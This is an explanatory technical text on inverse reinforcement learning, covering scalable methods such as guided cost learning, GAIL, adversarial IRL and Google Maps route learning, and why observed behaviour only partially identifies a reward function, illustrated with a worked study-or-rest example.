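Most of the methods described so far require the observer to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. This is easy with two states, but impractical or impossible when the observer can't list the states or doesn't know the transition probabilities.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe a situation, a problem Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. Ten variables with twenty possible values each give 20¹⁰ states, or about ten trillion. One round of repeated substitution has to consider every possible next state from every state, which would take a computer doing a billion billion operations a second about three years, unless most of the transitions were impossible. Unknown transition probabilities are a separate obstacle. Nobody can write down the chance of every outcome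 when a robot arm tips a cup of almonds, though it is possible to let the robot try it and watch what happens.

### Guided cost learning

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) uses sampled trajectories instead of solving the full planning problem. It starts from the older maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory's probability is exp(total reward)/Z. Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over every possible trajectory, which nobody can calculate in a large environment.

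It can be estimated from trials. The robot attempts the task, and each recorded trajectory gets a weight of exp(total reward) divided by the probability that the robot's current controller would produce that trajectory. The average weight estimates Z. Suppose there are only two trajectories, with exp(total reward) equal to 3 and 1, so that Z is 4. A controller that produces the first one 90% of the time gives weights of 3/0.9 and 1/0.1, and their average over many trials is 0.9 × 3.33 + 0.1 × 10 = 4. The division corrects for the controller's habits. In practice the estimate is poor if the controller hardly ever produces a good trajectory, so Finn and colleagues improved the controller as they went:

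1. Run the current controller a few times and add the trajectories to a pool.
2. Adjust the reward, represented by a neural network, to make the demonstrations more probable relative to the reweighted pool.
3. Improve the controller slightly under the new reward, and return to step 1.

The planning problem is then solved once, gradually, while the reward is still changing.

They tested this on a robot that had to slide a plate into a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm by hand. (A reward the researchers wrote themselves for the plate task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.) The learned controller placed the plate every time and poured successfully in 84.7% of attempts, while an earlier sampling method never succeeded in placing the plate and succeeded in 10% of attempts at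 pouring.

The learned reward did less well without its controller. When Finn and colleagues kept the reward for pouring and used it to train a new controller for new cup positions, the success rate was 34%. They concluded that for complex skills the reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the controller and discard the reward. They had also pushed the network towards rewards that rise steadily during a demonstration. This helps training, but it may have blurred what the reward meant, because a number that improves steadily as the plate nears the rack looks more like a long-term value than a reward for a single step.

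### Imitation with a discriminator

People who only want a controller may not need to recover the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016) argued this in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* and supported it with a proof. If an observer runs maximum causal entropy IRL with no restriction on the reward, then trains a policy on the recovered reward, that policy will take each action in each state exactly as often as the demonstrator, with later visits discounted. This is Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature counts, with a separate feature for every state-action pair. A learner can therefore try to match these frequencies directly, without recovering a reward first.

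Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains two neural networks against each other, a discriminator and the learner's policy. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator. The learner practises in the environment and adjusts its policy to raise the probability the discriminator gives to its own pairs. The learner doesn't need transition probabilities, because it only has to act and record what happens.

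In the study-or-rest example, suppose the learner studies on 50% of unskilled evenings and the demonstrator on 64%. The best possible discriminator gives a 51% chance that an evening of study, or one at the piano or organ, came from the demonstrator, and a 37% chance for an evening of rest. The learner responds by resting less. Once the learner's behavior matches the demonstrator's, the discriminator gives 50% for every kind of evening.

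So although GAIL can predict and reproduce behaviour, its final discriminator contains no information about what the demonstrator wanted. Its outputs earlier in training are no better as a reward, because they depend on how often people reach each state, which depends on the environment as well as on what they want.

### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the contest between learner and discriminator but designed the discriminator so that a reward could be read out of it. In the simplest version, the discriminator computes

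D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a neural network. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is one half, so f must equal log π(a|s), which under softmax choice is Q − V.

Used as a reward, f reproduces the behaviour exactly. In the example it gives −0.45 for studying, −1.02 for resting and −0.69 for playing either instrument. But these numbers give every state a long-term value of exactly 0, whatever the transition probabilities, so a person who received them would have no reason to plan ahead. The network has only learned to express the old policy as a reward, so f still predicts a 64% study rate with the bad textbook, which works only one time in four, while the true reward predicts 51%.

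Fu and colleagues therefore split f in two:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The h terms are a form of potential shaping, which cannot change behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The hope is that h will absorb the long-term value and leave the reward in g. Fu and colleagues proved that g then equals the true reward, and h the true long-term value, each up to a constant, under three conditions:

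- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The states are linked. Two states are linked if a person could reach either of them in one step from some common state, and a chain of such links must connect all of them.

The study-or-rest example meets the last two conditions but not the first, because studying and resting have different rewards in the same state. A state-only reward can still fit the behaviour perfectly by making a skilled evening worth 0.39 more than an unskilled one. This reward leaves out the tedium of studying and offsets the omission by giving the skill a lower value than it really has. With the bad textbook, it predicts a study rate of 60%, which is closer to the true 51% than the copied policy's rate.

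The best-known test used a simulated four-legged "ant". Fu and colleagues trained an expert program to run forwards, hid its reward, and recovered a state-only reward from its movements. They then shrank and disabled two front legs and trained a new policy on the recovered reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a gait that was not in the demonstrations. It scored an average of 130.3 over five runs. The policy that GAIL learned by imitation scored −58.8 on the same disabled body and failed to move forward.

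Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the recovered reward was good enough to produce a sensible new gait but far from equivalent to the true one. When imitating on the undamaged ant, GAIL scored 1,358.7 and an unrestricted version of adversarial IRL scored 1,238.6, so imitation scores alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer the method that recovers a reward.

Later tests of adversarial IRL gave mixed results. *oIRL* (2020) used it as a baseline and reported that it scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, but −11.6 on an ant whose legs had doubled in length. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still gave the state-only condition for recovering the reward up to a constant. That condition is too strict for most questions about people, because effort, boredom and price depend on actions.

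### Readers of serialised fiction

Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang relax it in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (2026), which Rawat and Rust describe in their survey. They studied people who read fiction in instalments and decide after each one whether to continue. A reader may pay for a dull chapter to reach the next good one, so the decision to continue reflects both the reward of this chapter and the value of the rest of the story.

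Lee, Sudhir and Wang let the reward depend on the action and used the option of quitting to fix the scale. They assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of 0 and nothing afterwards, which economists call an anchor action. This assumption stops the shaping term from trading off freely against the reward. The state included the text of the chapters, which neural networks processed, and the model allowed readers to differ in ways that the data did not record. No one could have listed these states, or written down what readers expected of the next chapter given the present one.

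They then used the estimated rewards to simulate other pricing schemes. In the simulations, free access to weaker episodes helped readers who were willing to pay a lot to keep going, and could increase what they bought later. Charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free raised revenue. A model that only predicted who reads on could identify the episodes where readers leave. But the researchers could not say what a reader would do if a dull episode became free without knowing how much of the reader's persistence came from enjoying that episode and how much from wanting to read the ones after it.

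Some evidence also suggests that the estimates hold up outside the data that produced them. According to Rawat and Rust, a model fitted to the control group in a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour changed. This supports the forecasts, but the split between enjoyment and anticipation still depends partly on the assumption about quitting.

### Estimating from records alone

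GAIL and adversarial IRL need a learner that can try actions in its environment. Economists and doctors usually have only records of past decisions and no safe way to experiment. Two recent lines of work estimate rewards from such records without first estimating the transition probabilities.

Hotz and Miller's shortcut needs the discounted feature counts that follow each action, which they computed from transition probabilities. In *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt keep this shortcut but learn the counts from consecutive records. The count from tonight onwards equals tonight's features plus 0.9 times the count from tomorrow onwards, so the observer can look for counts that satisfy this relation on average across the recorded pairs of evenings. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement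 learning.

In the example, a person who studies tonight can expect 9 discounted evenings of using the skill, compared with 7.67 for one who rests. The observer estimates both numbers from the records, without having to estimate how often studying works. The observer then fits the reward weights as Hotz and Miller did, and applies a final correction that makes the weights insensitive to small errors in the counts.

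The basic version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the counts are weighted sums of functions chosen in advance. Rawat and Rust report that, by Adusumilli and Eckardt's own account, the older likelihood methods make better use of the data if the transitions follow a simple known formula, but lose this advantage as the transitions require a more complex one. Adusumilli and Eckardt also offer a more flexible version that repeatedly fits a prediction model to its own previous output. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) object in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* that procedures of this kind can diverge outside simple linear cases.

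Their own estimator, GLADIUS, deals with a bias caused by luck in the recorded transitions. The bias arises when an estimator chooses Q values that minimise the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, using the next state that happened to occur. With the bad textbook, an evening of study leads to a state worth 11.93 one time in four and to a state worth 7.23 otherwise. Because of this randomness, even the correct values leave an average squared gap of about 3.4 for studying. An estimator that tries to shrink this gap will distort the values, making the lucky and unlucky states seem closer in value than they are.

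GLADIUS trains one neural network for Q and another for the average value of the next state. It uses the second network to estimate how much of the squared gap comes from chance, and subtracts that part. The first network is trained to make the recorded choices probable and keep the remaining gap small. The reward is then Q minus γ times the second network's output. Kang and colleagues also need an anchor action, and they assume that the networks can represent the true values. Under their assumptions, they prove that training reaches the right answer, with a statistical error that halves when the data quadruple. They tested GLADIUS in simulations of Rust's bus-engine problem and a version with far more state variables, where it matched or beat the existing methods.

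The analysis also shows that imitation is strictly easier than recovering the reward. A model can predict behaviour if it makes the recorded choices probable, but to recover the reward it must also satisfy the Bellman equation. An observer can therefore predict a person's behaviour very well and still have a poor estimate of what the person values.

Both estimators also assume that people's expectations match what actually happens, which Rawat and Rust call a strong implicit assumption. Suppose studying works one time in four, but students believe it always works and so study on 64% of evenings. An observer who knows the rewards for studying and resting, and who estimates how often studying works from the recorded outcomes, would infer a reward of 1.02 for using the skill, about twice the true 0.5. The observer would mistake the students' excessive optimism about the book for devotion to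 music.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a road network of about 200 million states, one for each road segment. The network is large, but its transitions are known because outcomes on a road map are certain. The data came from two weeks of anonymised trips by people using the app's navigation, with 110 million trips for training and 10 million earlier or later ones for testing. An average drive covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments.

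A reward suits this task better than a copied policy because every destination creates a different planning problem. The reward for crossing a bridge stays the same wherever the driver is going, although the long-term value of being on the bridge depends on the destination. Google can compute all the rewards once, store them, and use a fast search to find the best route for any request.

Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions, gave each its own reward model, and merged segments where the driver has no choice of exit. They also introduced receding horizon inverse planning. For the first H steps, they assume softmax choice and compute over all possible continuations, which is realistic but slow. Beyond that, they assume the driver takes the best route to the destination, which a standard shortest-path search finds quickly. An infinite H gives maximum entropy IRL, and an H of 1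 gives Bayesian IRL's choice rule. An H of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too, weighing nearby options carefully and approximating the rest, though a better fit to routes is only indirect evidence of that.

The often-quoted gain of 16 to 24% is in exact matches, meaning recommendations identical to the traveller's whole route. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

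| Measure | Baseline | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide: exact match | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Driving, worldwide: overlap with the actual route | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Driving, nine test cities: exact match | 42.7% | 50.3% |
| Two-wheelers, nine test cities: exact match | 44.8% | 55.6% |

The 16% is thus a relative gain, equal to about seven percentage points. The 24% is for scooters and other two-wheelers, for which worldwide data did not exist. Overlap improved less, which suggests that many of the baseline's "wrong" routes were nearly right. The drivers also had navigation on, so its suggestions may have influenced their routes. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports that the new rewards also brought improvements in live experiments with users, but gives no figures.

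Most of the gain came from using a larger reward model. With a simple weighted sum of road features, the new method matched 45.5% of drives in the nine cities. It matched 50.3% after Barnes and colleagues replaced the sum with a small neural network plus a separate adjustable number for every permitted move from one road segment to the next. The worldwide version of that model has about 360 million adjustable numbers. Maximum entropy IRL matched 50.1% with the same large reward model.

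Those 360 million numbers are hard to read as preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it has a gate, so the baseline sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers used the road regularly, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This reward corrects a mistake in the map and doesn't necessarily mean that drivers like the road. It improves the recommendations as long as the mistake remains, but if someone corrected the map and left the reward in place, the app could start sending drivers down that road when they would prefer another route.

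## Reward functions that behaviour cannot tell apart

A large reward for driving past the gate in Nottingham would explain why drivers use that road, but so would a mistake in the map. Recording more trips would not show which explanation is right. Every application of IRL has this difficulty to some degree. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data on a person's behaviour would single it out, and partially identified if the data would only narrow it down to a set of possible reward functions. Under all the standard models of choice, behaviour in a single environment only partially identifies the reward.

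This problem would remain even with perfect data and a correct model. From here on, we assume the observer knows the exact probability of each action in each state, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the rule the person uses to choose actions.

### What a perfect planner reveals

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, as Ng and Russell found, and so does any other constant reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no experiment can rule this explanation out. A person who is indifferent between all options may do anything, including what a person with strong preferences would do. A method that always recognised indifferent people would therefore misjudge some people who have preferences. Amin and Singh require a method to be right only when the person prefers some options to others.

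A perfect planner's choices also stay the same if we multiply every reward by a positive number or add the same number to each. A student with rewards of −1 for studying, 0 for resting and 0.5 for using the skill will act just as they would with −10, 0 and 5, or with 2, 3 and 3.5. Multiplying changes the unit, like counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding a constant gives the student an income that arrives whatever they do. (If they could end the process by quitting, the income would be a reason to stay.)

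Some reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour as each other in every environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial for that reason. They standardise rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. They use the term experimental unidentifiability for rewards that differ in substance but fit the same behaviour in the environment that was observed.

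The student who always studies at the first opportunity illustrates the second category. One reward function that fits this behaviour gives 1 for every action the student takes and 0 for every other action. Another gives 7 for studying, 0 for using the skill and any number below 0.7 for resting. A student with this second reward function would study for pleasure and get nothing from using the skill.

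Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general recipe for such rewards, which they call an optimality-preserving transformation. The observer picks any number ψ(s) for each state, to serve as its new long-term value, and then chooses rewards so that

r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) ψ(s′) ≤ ψ(s), with equality for the optimal actions and only for those

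Setting ψ to 7 for the unskilled state and 0 for the skilled one gives the second reward above. Studying must then have a reward of exactly 7, and resting must have a reward below 7 − 0.9 × 7 = 0.7. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policies exactly when this procedure can turn one into the other. We can freely choose each state's new value ψ and the amount by which each rejected action falls short of it.

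Even this result assumes that the observer sees every optimal action. If a skilled person likes the piano and the organ equally but always plays the piano, an observer may wrongly conclude that the person likes the organ less. A person who acts optimally also leaves many states unvisited. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that the reward in those states could be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there worthwhile.

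### What noisy choices reveal

Softmax choice reveals more, because people take a slightly worse action often and a much worse one rarely. It even reveals the scale of the rewards, but only because the noise scale is fixed at 1. Doubling every reward in the example raises the study rate from 64% to 74%.

As Hotz and Miller's formula showed, choice frequencies give only differences in Q between actions in the same state, such as studying's 0.57 advantage over resting. Nobody chooses between resting while unskilled and playing the piano while skilled, so we can't use choice frequencies to compare their Q-values.

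With n states and k actions in each, Cao and colleagues count n × k rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which is n too few. The example has four rewards and two independent frequencies, the study rate and the share of evenings at the piano, which is two too few. Rawat and Rust also count the discount factor and the person's beliefs about the transitions as unknowns, which would make nine unknowns in the example, with the same two frequencies to find them from.

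The n missing numbers are the long-term values of the states. Under softmax choice, log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward function, and a person with that reward would behave as observed and have V as their value function. This can be checked by substituting the reward into the soft Bellman equation. The terms in γ cancel, leaving log Σ exp(log π(a|s) + V(s)), which equals V(s) because the probabilities add up to 1.

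The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which gives r = log π, the reward that unrestricted adversarial IRL learned. Computing this reward requires no planning model or transition probabilities. It fits any softmax behaviour perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a reward is right. In the student's case, it explains why they study more often than they rest only by making studying more rewarding.

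### Potential shaping

Suppose that r and r′ are two reward functions that produce the same softmax behaviour, with long-term values V and V′. If we write out the formula above for each and subtract one from the other, log π disappears. Calling the difference in values h(s) = V(s) − V′(s), we get

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

This change to the reward is potential shaping, and h is the potential. It works like a charge and a refund. The person pays h(s) on leaving state s and receives h(s′), discounted by one step, on reaching the next state. One step later they pay h(s′) to leave that state, which cancels what they received. Over a whole sequence of states, the additions come to

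[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ²[γh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + … = −h(s₀)

Only the first subtraction, h(s), is left, and it is the same whatever the person does. The Q value of every action in state s therefore falls by h(s), and so does V(s). Softmax probabilities depend only on Q − V, so they don't change. Skalse and colleagues prove this for both ordinary and soft values.

Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case where h equals −c/(1 − γ) in every state. This accounts for one of the two missing numbers in the example, and we can remove it by setting h(unskilled) to 0. Changing the other, h(skilled), moves reward between studying and using the skill.

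If h(skilled) = 5, the reward for studying becomes −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, resting stays at 0, and the reward for using the skill becomes 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0. A student with these rewards loves the course and gets nothing from music, whereas the original student finds studying tedious and wants to play music. Both study on 64% of evenings while unskilled.

The rival student enjoys studying so much yet rests on 36% of evenings because they can enjoy the course only once, and putting off that pleasure by a day reduces its value by only a tenth. After one evening of study they are skilled and have nothing left to study. The rival's reward of 3.5 for studying is also the long-term value that studying had for a perfect planner with the original rewards. In effect, the rival reward counts the later benefits of the skill as enjoyment of the evening of study.

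The two students behave differently if the course stops teaching the skill. Studying and resting then both lead back to the unskilled state, so only the immediate rewards matter. The original student finds the course tedious and no longer benefits from it, and studies on exp(−1)/(1 + exp(−1)) = 27% of evenings. The rival can enjoy the course every evening and studies on exp(3.5)/(1 + exp(3.5)) = 97%.

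The table shows four of the infinitely many rewards that fit the original behaviour, and the study rate each one predicts if the course always works, works one time in four, or never works.

| h(skilled) | Study | Rest | Use the skill | Always works | One in four | Never works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 64% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 0 (original) | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 64% | 51% | 27% |
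| 1.74 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.33 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 5 (rival) | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 64% | 80% | 97% |

The third row is the trivial estimate log π, with 1.02 added to every reward so that resting comes to 0.

### Rewards that depend on the outcome

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a way to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning, before it became a problem for IRL. Programmers often add extra rewards to guide a program towards its goal, but these can backfire. A robot that earns a bonus for each step towards a door, and loses nothing for steps away from it, can collect more reward by walking in circles than by going through. Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards built from a potential never change which policies are optimal, and that, apart from rescaling, no other change is guaranteed to preserve them unless one knows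 more about the environment.

Ng and colleagues' guarantee holds in every environment with the same discount factor because their extra reward depends on the state the person actually reaches. A student would receive the extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on becoming skilled. If the course stopped working, the student would never receive it, studying would bring −1 again, and the predicted study rate would return to the original 27%. The rival reward in the table attaches the 4.5 to the act of studying instead, so the guarantee doesn't cover it if the course stops working. As long as the course always works, the two versions are indistinguishable, because everyone who studies also becomes skilled.

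This second kind of ambiguity arises when the reward, r(s,a,s′), also depends on the next state. A person choosing an action doesn't yet know the outcome, so only the average reward over the possible outcomes affects the choice. Any change to the reward that keeps this average the same for every action leaves behaviour unchanged. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution because it redistributes reward across successor states.

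Outcomes that never happen have no weight in the average, so their rewards can be anything. The predictions of 27% and 97% differ because the two reward functions assign different rewards to an evening of study that leaves the student unskilled, which never happened while the course always worked. The original assigns it −1 and the rival assigns it 3.5.

When an action has several possible outcomes, the observer can also raise the reward for one and lower it for another. Suppose people use the bad textbook, which works one time in four, and study on 51% of evenings. They may find every evening of study equally tedious, with a reward of −1. Or they may get 5 when they succeed and −3 when they fail, which also averages −1 (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × (−3)). If a new edition works every time, people with the first reward function will study on 64% of evenings and people with the second on 80%.

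An observer can rule out redistribution by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action, as most of the methods in earlier sections do. Potential shaping is still possible, but the shaped reward then has the old transition probabilities built into it, as in the table. This is a substantive assumption about people, who often care a great deal about the outcome of an action, such as whether they pass or fail.

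### The exact extent of the ambiguity

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same softmax policy exactly when some combination of potential shaping and successor-state redistribution turns one into the other. This holds both for people whose choices follow a softmax over the ordinary values, as in Bayesian IRL, and for people who maximise reward plus causal entropy. But the two models give different sets of rewards for the same behaviour, which is why their earlier estimates for studying were so different (+1.2 and −1).

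For perfect planners, the set is much larger, because it contains every reward that an optimality-preserving transformation can reach. An observer therefore learns more from people who make noisy choices than from people who always choose the best action, provided the noise has the assumed form. Suppose the student could also go out in the evening. If they studied every time, an observer would learn that they like studying most, but not whether they would rather rest or go out. If they made softmax choices, the frequency of each choice would show the order of all three options and the distances between them.

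All the rewards that fit a softmax policy rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Rewards that fit an optimal policy need only agree on which policies are best.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

If the observer wants a program to do the demonstrator's task in the demonstrator's environment, any reward in the set works. A program studies at once whether it optimises the rival reward or the original.

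Some predictions about new situations are also the same whichever reward in the set is the true one. Suppose a relative offers to pay the student for each evening of study, and the payment is worth 1 unit of reward. The original reward for studying rises from −1 to 0 and the rival one from 3.5 to 4.5. Both then predict a study rate of 67%, because the transitions haven't changed and the potential shaping still cancels. The same applies to Rust's question about more expensive engines, since a price rise doesn't change how engines wear out, but the observer has to know how much reward a dollar is worth. Rawat and Rust cite research by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues showing that important classes of predictions don't depend on which reward is the true one.

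### When it matters

The most obvious danger is a change in the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At distance 0, both rank all policies in the same order. At larger distances, someone with one reward could lose more if a program optimised the other. In the original environment, all the rewards that fit a softmax policy are at distance 0 from one another. Any change in the transition probabilities, even a slight one in a single state, raises distances within this set to as much as 1. The same happens if the observer applies the reward with a slightly different discount factor.

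The bad textbook shows how a tiny change can have a large effect. Suppose success brings a reward of 299 and failure brings −101. The average reward rises from −1 to +3 when the book works 26% of the time instead of 25%. Larger rewards and penalties would make the jump larger.

This result describes the worst case. Few observers would believe in a reward of 299 for one good evening with a textbook, and limits on the size of rewards rule out such extremes. But the prediction then depends partly on those limits, and the observer should say so. The rival reward in the table has no extreme values, yet its prediction for the broken course is still wrong by 70 percentage points. The observer would need evidence beyond the original behaviour, such as choices made in a second environment, to choose between the two rewards.

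Judgements about welfare can go wrong even if nothing in the environment changes. Suppose a benefactor could make an unskilled person skilled overnight, without study. With the original reward, being skilled is worth 11.93 and being unskilled is worth 10.19, so the gift would be worth 1.74. With the rival reward, being unskilled is still worth 10.19 but being skilled is worth only 6.93. The gift would leave the person 3.26 worse off, because they would lose their chance to take the course. Both rewards fit the same records, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether to give people the skill.

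The same applies to anyone who simply wants to know what a person cares about. Skalse and Abate wrote their analysis mainly for this use, which requires the inferred reward to match the person's real motives as closely as possible. A friend choosing a present for the student would want to know whether the student loves music or the course, but couldn't work this out from the 64% study rate.

Long-term values are also only partly identified. From behaviour in one environment, the observer can learn that studying tonight is worth 0.57 more to the student than resting, counting all later consequences, because this difference is the same for every reward in the set. But the observer can't learn how much better it is to be skilled than unskilled, or even whether it is better.

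## What extra evidence narrows the reward down

Behaviour in one environment doesn't determine the long-term value of each state, so an observer can't tell whether the student in the example loves music or the course. The observer can settle this by assuming more about the reward or by watching choices in other circumstances. Both approaches usually rely on an assumption that the observer can't fully test with the data.

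### Knowing one reward in every state

The study of serialised fiction fixed the reward for quitting at 0, which made quitting an anchor action. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that one action with a known reward in each state is enough to recover all the other rewards, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. Call the anchor action a₀. The softmax rule for a₀ rearranges to

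V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a₀) V(s′)

The observer knows everything in this equation except V, and exactly one V satisfies it. The observer can then compute the other rewards from V and the choice probabilities, as in the previous section.

Suppose the anchors are resting, with a reward of 0, and playing the organ, with a reward of 0.5. The equation then gives long-term values of 10.19 for being unskilled and 11.93 for being skilled, and a reward of −1 for studying. But an observer who doesn't know how enjoyable the organ is might set both anchors to 0, as economists often do. The long-term value of being skilled then falls to 6.93 and the reward for studying rises to 3.5, so the observer ends up with the rival student's rewards.

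The lecture note calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", which is true of the fit because, for any softmax behaviour, there is a reward with those anchors that explains it. But Kang and colleagues explain that an arbitrary anchor value is justified only if any reward that fits the behaviour will do. Recovering the true reward requires an accurate anchor value. An error of 0.1 in the reward for the organ recurs every evening, so it changes V(skilled) by 1 and the inferred reward for studying by 0.9.

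Good anchors are easier to find for firms than for people. *Deep PQR* (2020) suggests using inaction, since a firm that stays out of a market earns nothing from it, but it is less obvious how much a person values an evening of rest. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that the observer can instead fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Knowing how much skilled people enjoy a typical evening would then work as well as knowing how much they enjoy the organ.

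### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer can also assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Adversarial IRL needs both this assumption and the condition that all the states are linked to recover the true reward. Cao and colleagues found that the original statement of that condition was imprecise about the actions involved and, on some readings, too weak. They proved an exact version and extended it to actions with uncertain outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, each state also needs at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

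Unlike an anchor, this assumption has consequences that an observer can test. If the reward doesn't depend on the action, two actions that lead to the same place must be equally common. Skilled people in the example divide their evenings equally between the piano and the organ, which is consistent with the assumption. A 60:40 split would have refuted it.

Another test is to observe the student in a course that teaches nothing. Studying and resting then both leave the student unskilled, so a state-only reward predicts studying on 50% of evenings. The student in the example would study on 27%, which shows that the state-only assumption is wrong, although it fitted the original behaviour perfectly.

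### Choices before a deadline

People reveal more about their rewards when they know that a process will end. Suppose the student is about to move abroad and will never play again. On the last evening only the immediate rewards matter, and an unskilled student studies with a probability of 27%. From this the observer can infer that studying is worth 1 less than resting. With two evenings left the probability is 45%, and with three it is 56%. The increase depends on how good a skilled evening is, so the observer can use the 45% to work out that playing is worth 0.5 more than resting.

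*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives the general conditions under which this is possible, for softmax choice in environments where every action has only one possible outcome. As with the taxi routes, the probability of a sequence then rises exponentially with its total reward, so an observer can infer the difference in total reward between any two sequences with the same start from behaviour. The observer still has to divide the totals into single rewards, which is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only the totals. This requires enough receipts with different combinations of items.

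Kim and colleagues represent the environment as a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If every node can eventually lead to every other, then given a long enough horizon, the observer can recover every reward up to one constant if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. A computer can check this quickly even for large graphs. This result doesn't cover the example, which has no loops back from skilled to unskilled, but Kim and colleagues prove that it is also sufficient for some starting node to be able to reach every node in the same number of steps, and the example meets that condition.

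A connected graph is aperiodic if at least one action lets the person stay in place. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who studies mice in a maze to let the mice stay still. A commuter who always alternates between home and work has no such action, so the observer could add c to every reward at home and subtract c/γ from every reward at work without changing the commuter's choices.

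Cao and colleagues extend the result to uncertain outcomes, but the observer must know what the person's final state is worth to them. In the example, we assumed the skill is worthless after the move. If the student secretly hopes to find a piano abroad, the last evening's choice also reflects that hope, and the observer will underestimate how tedious studying is.

### The same rewards in two environments

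Cao and colleagues' main remedy is to observe people with the same rewards in two different environments. Each environment has its own policy, transition probabilities and long-term values, which we can label 1 and 2. The formula from the previous section applies to both:

r(s,a) = log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′)

r(s,a) = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ Σ p₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′)

The rewards are the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal. With n states and k actions in each, this gives n × k linear equations for the 2n unknown values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes no choices. If that is the only one left, Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing. They prove that the observer can then either recover the reward up to a constant or conclude that no single reward explains both policies.

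For the student, the second environment can be an equally tedious course that teaches nothing. Unskilled people study there on 26.9% of evenings. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the log of the ratio of their probabilities is simply the difference in reward:

r(study) − r(rest) = ln(0.269/0.731) = −1

In the original environment, the log of the ratio was 0.571, which also includes the value of becoming skilled:

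0.571 = −1 + 0.9 × (V(skilled) − V(unskilled))

Being skilled is therefore worth 1.745 more than being unskilled. To compare playing with resting, we can use the fact that both leave the person in the same state:

r(play) = ln(0.5) + 0.1 V(skilled)

r(rest) = ln(0.361) + 0.1 V(unskilled)

The difference is −0.693 + 1.019 + 0.1745 = 0.50. The observer now knows that studying is 1 worse than resting and that playing is 0.5 better, and lacks only the constant. The observer can rule out the rival reward because it predicted a study rate of 97% in the useless course. The benefactor from the previous section can go ahead and make the student skilled overnight, because the gift is worth 1.745 whatever the constant.

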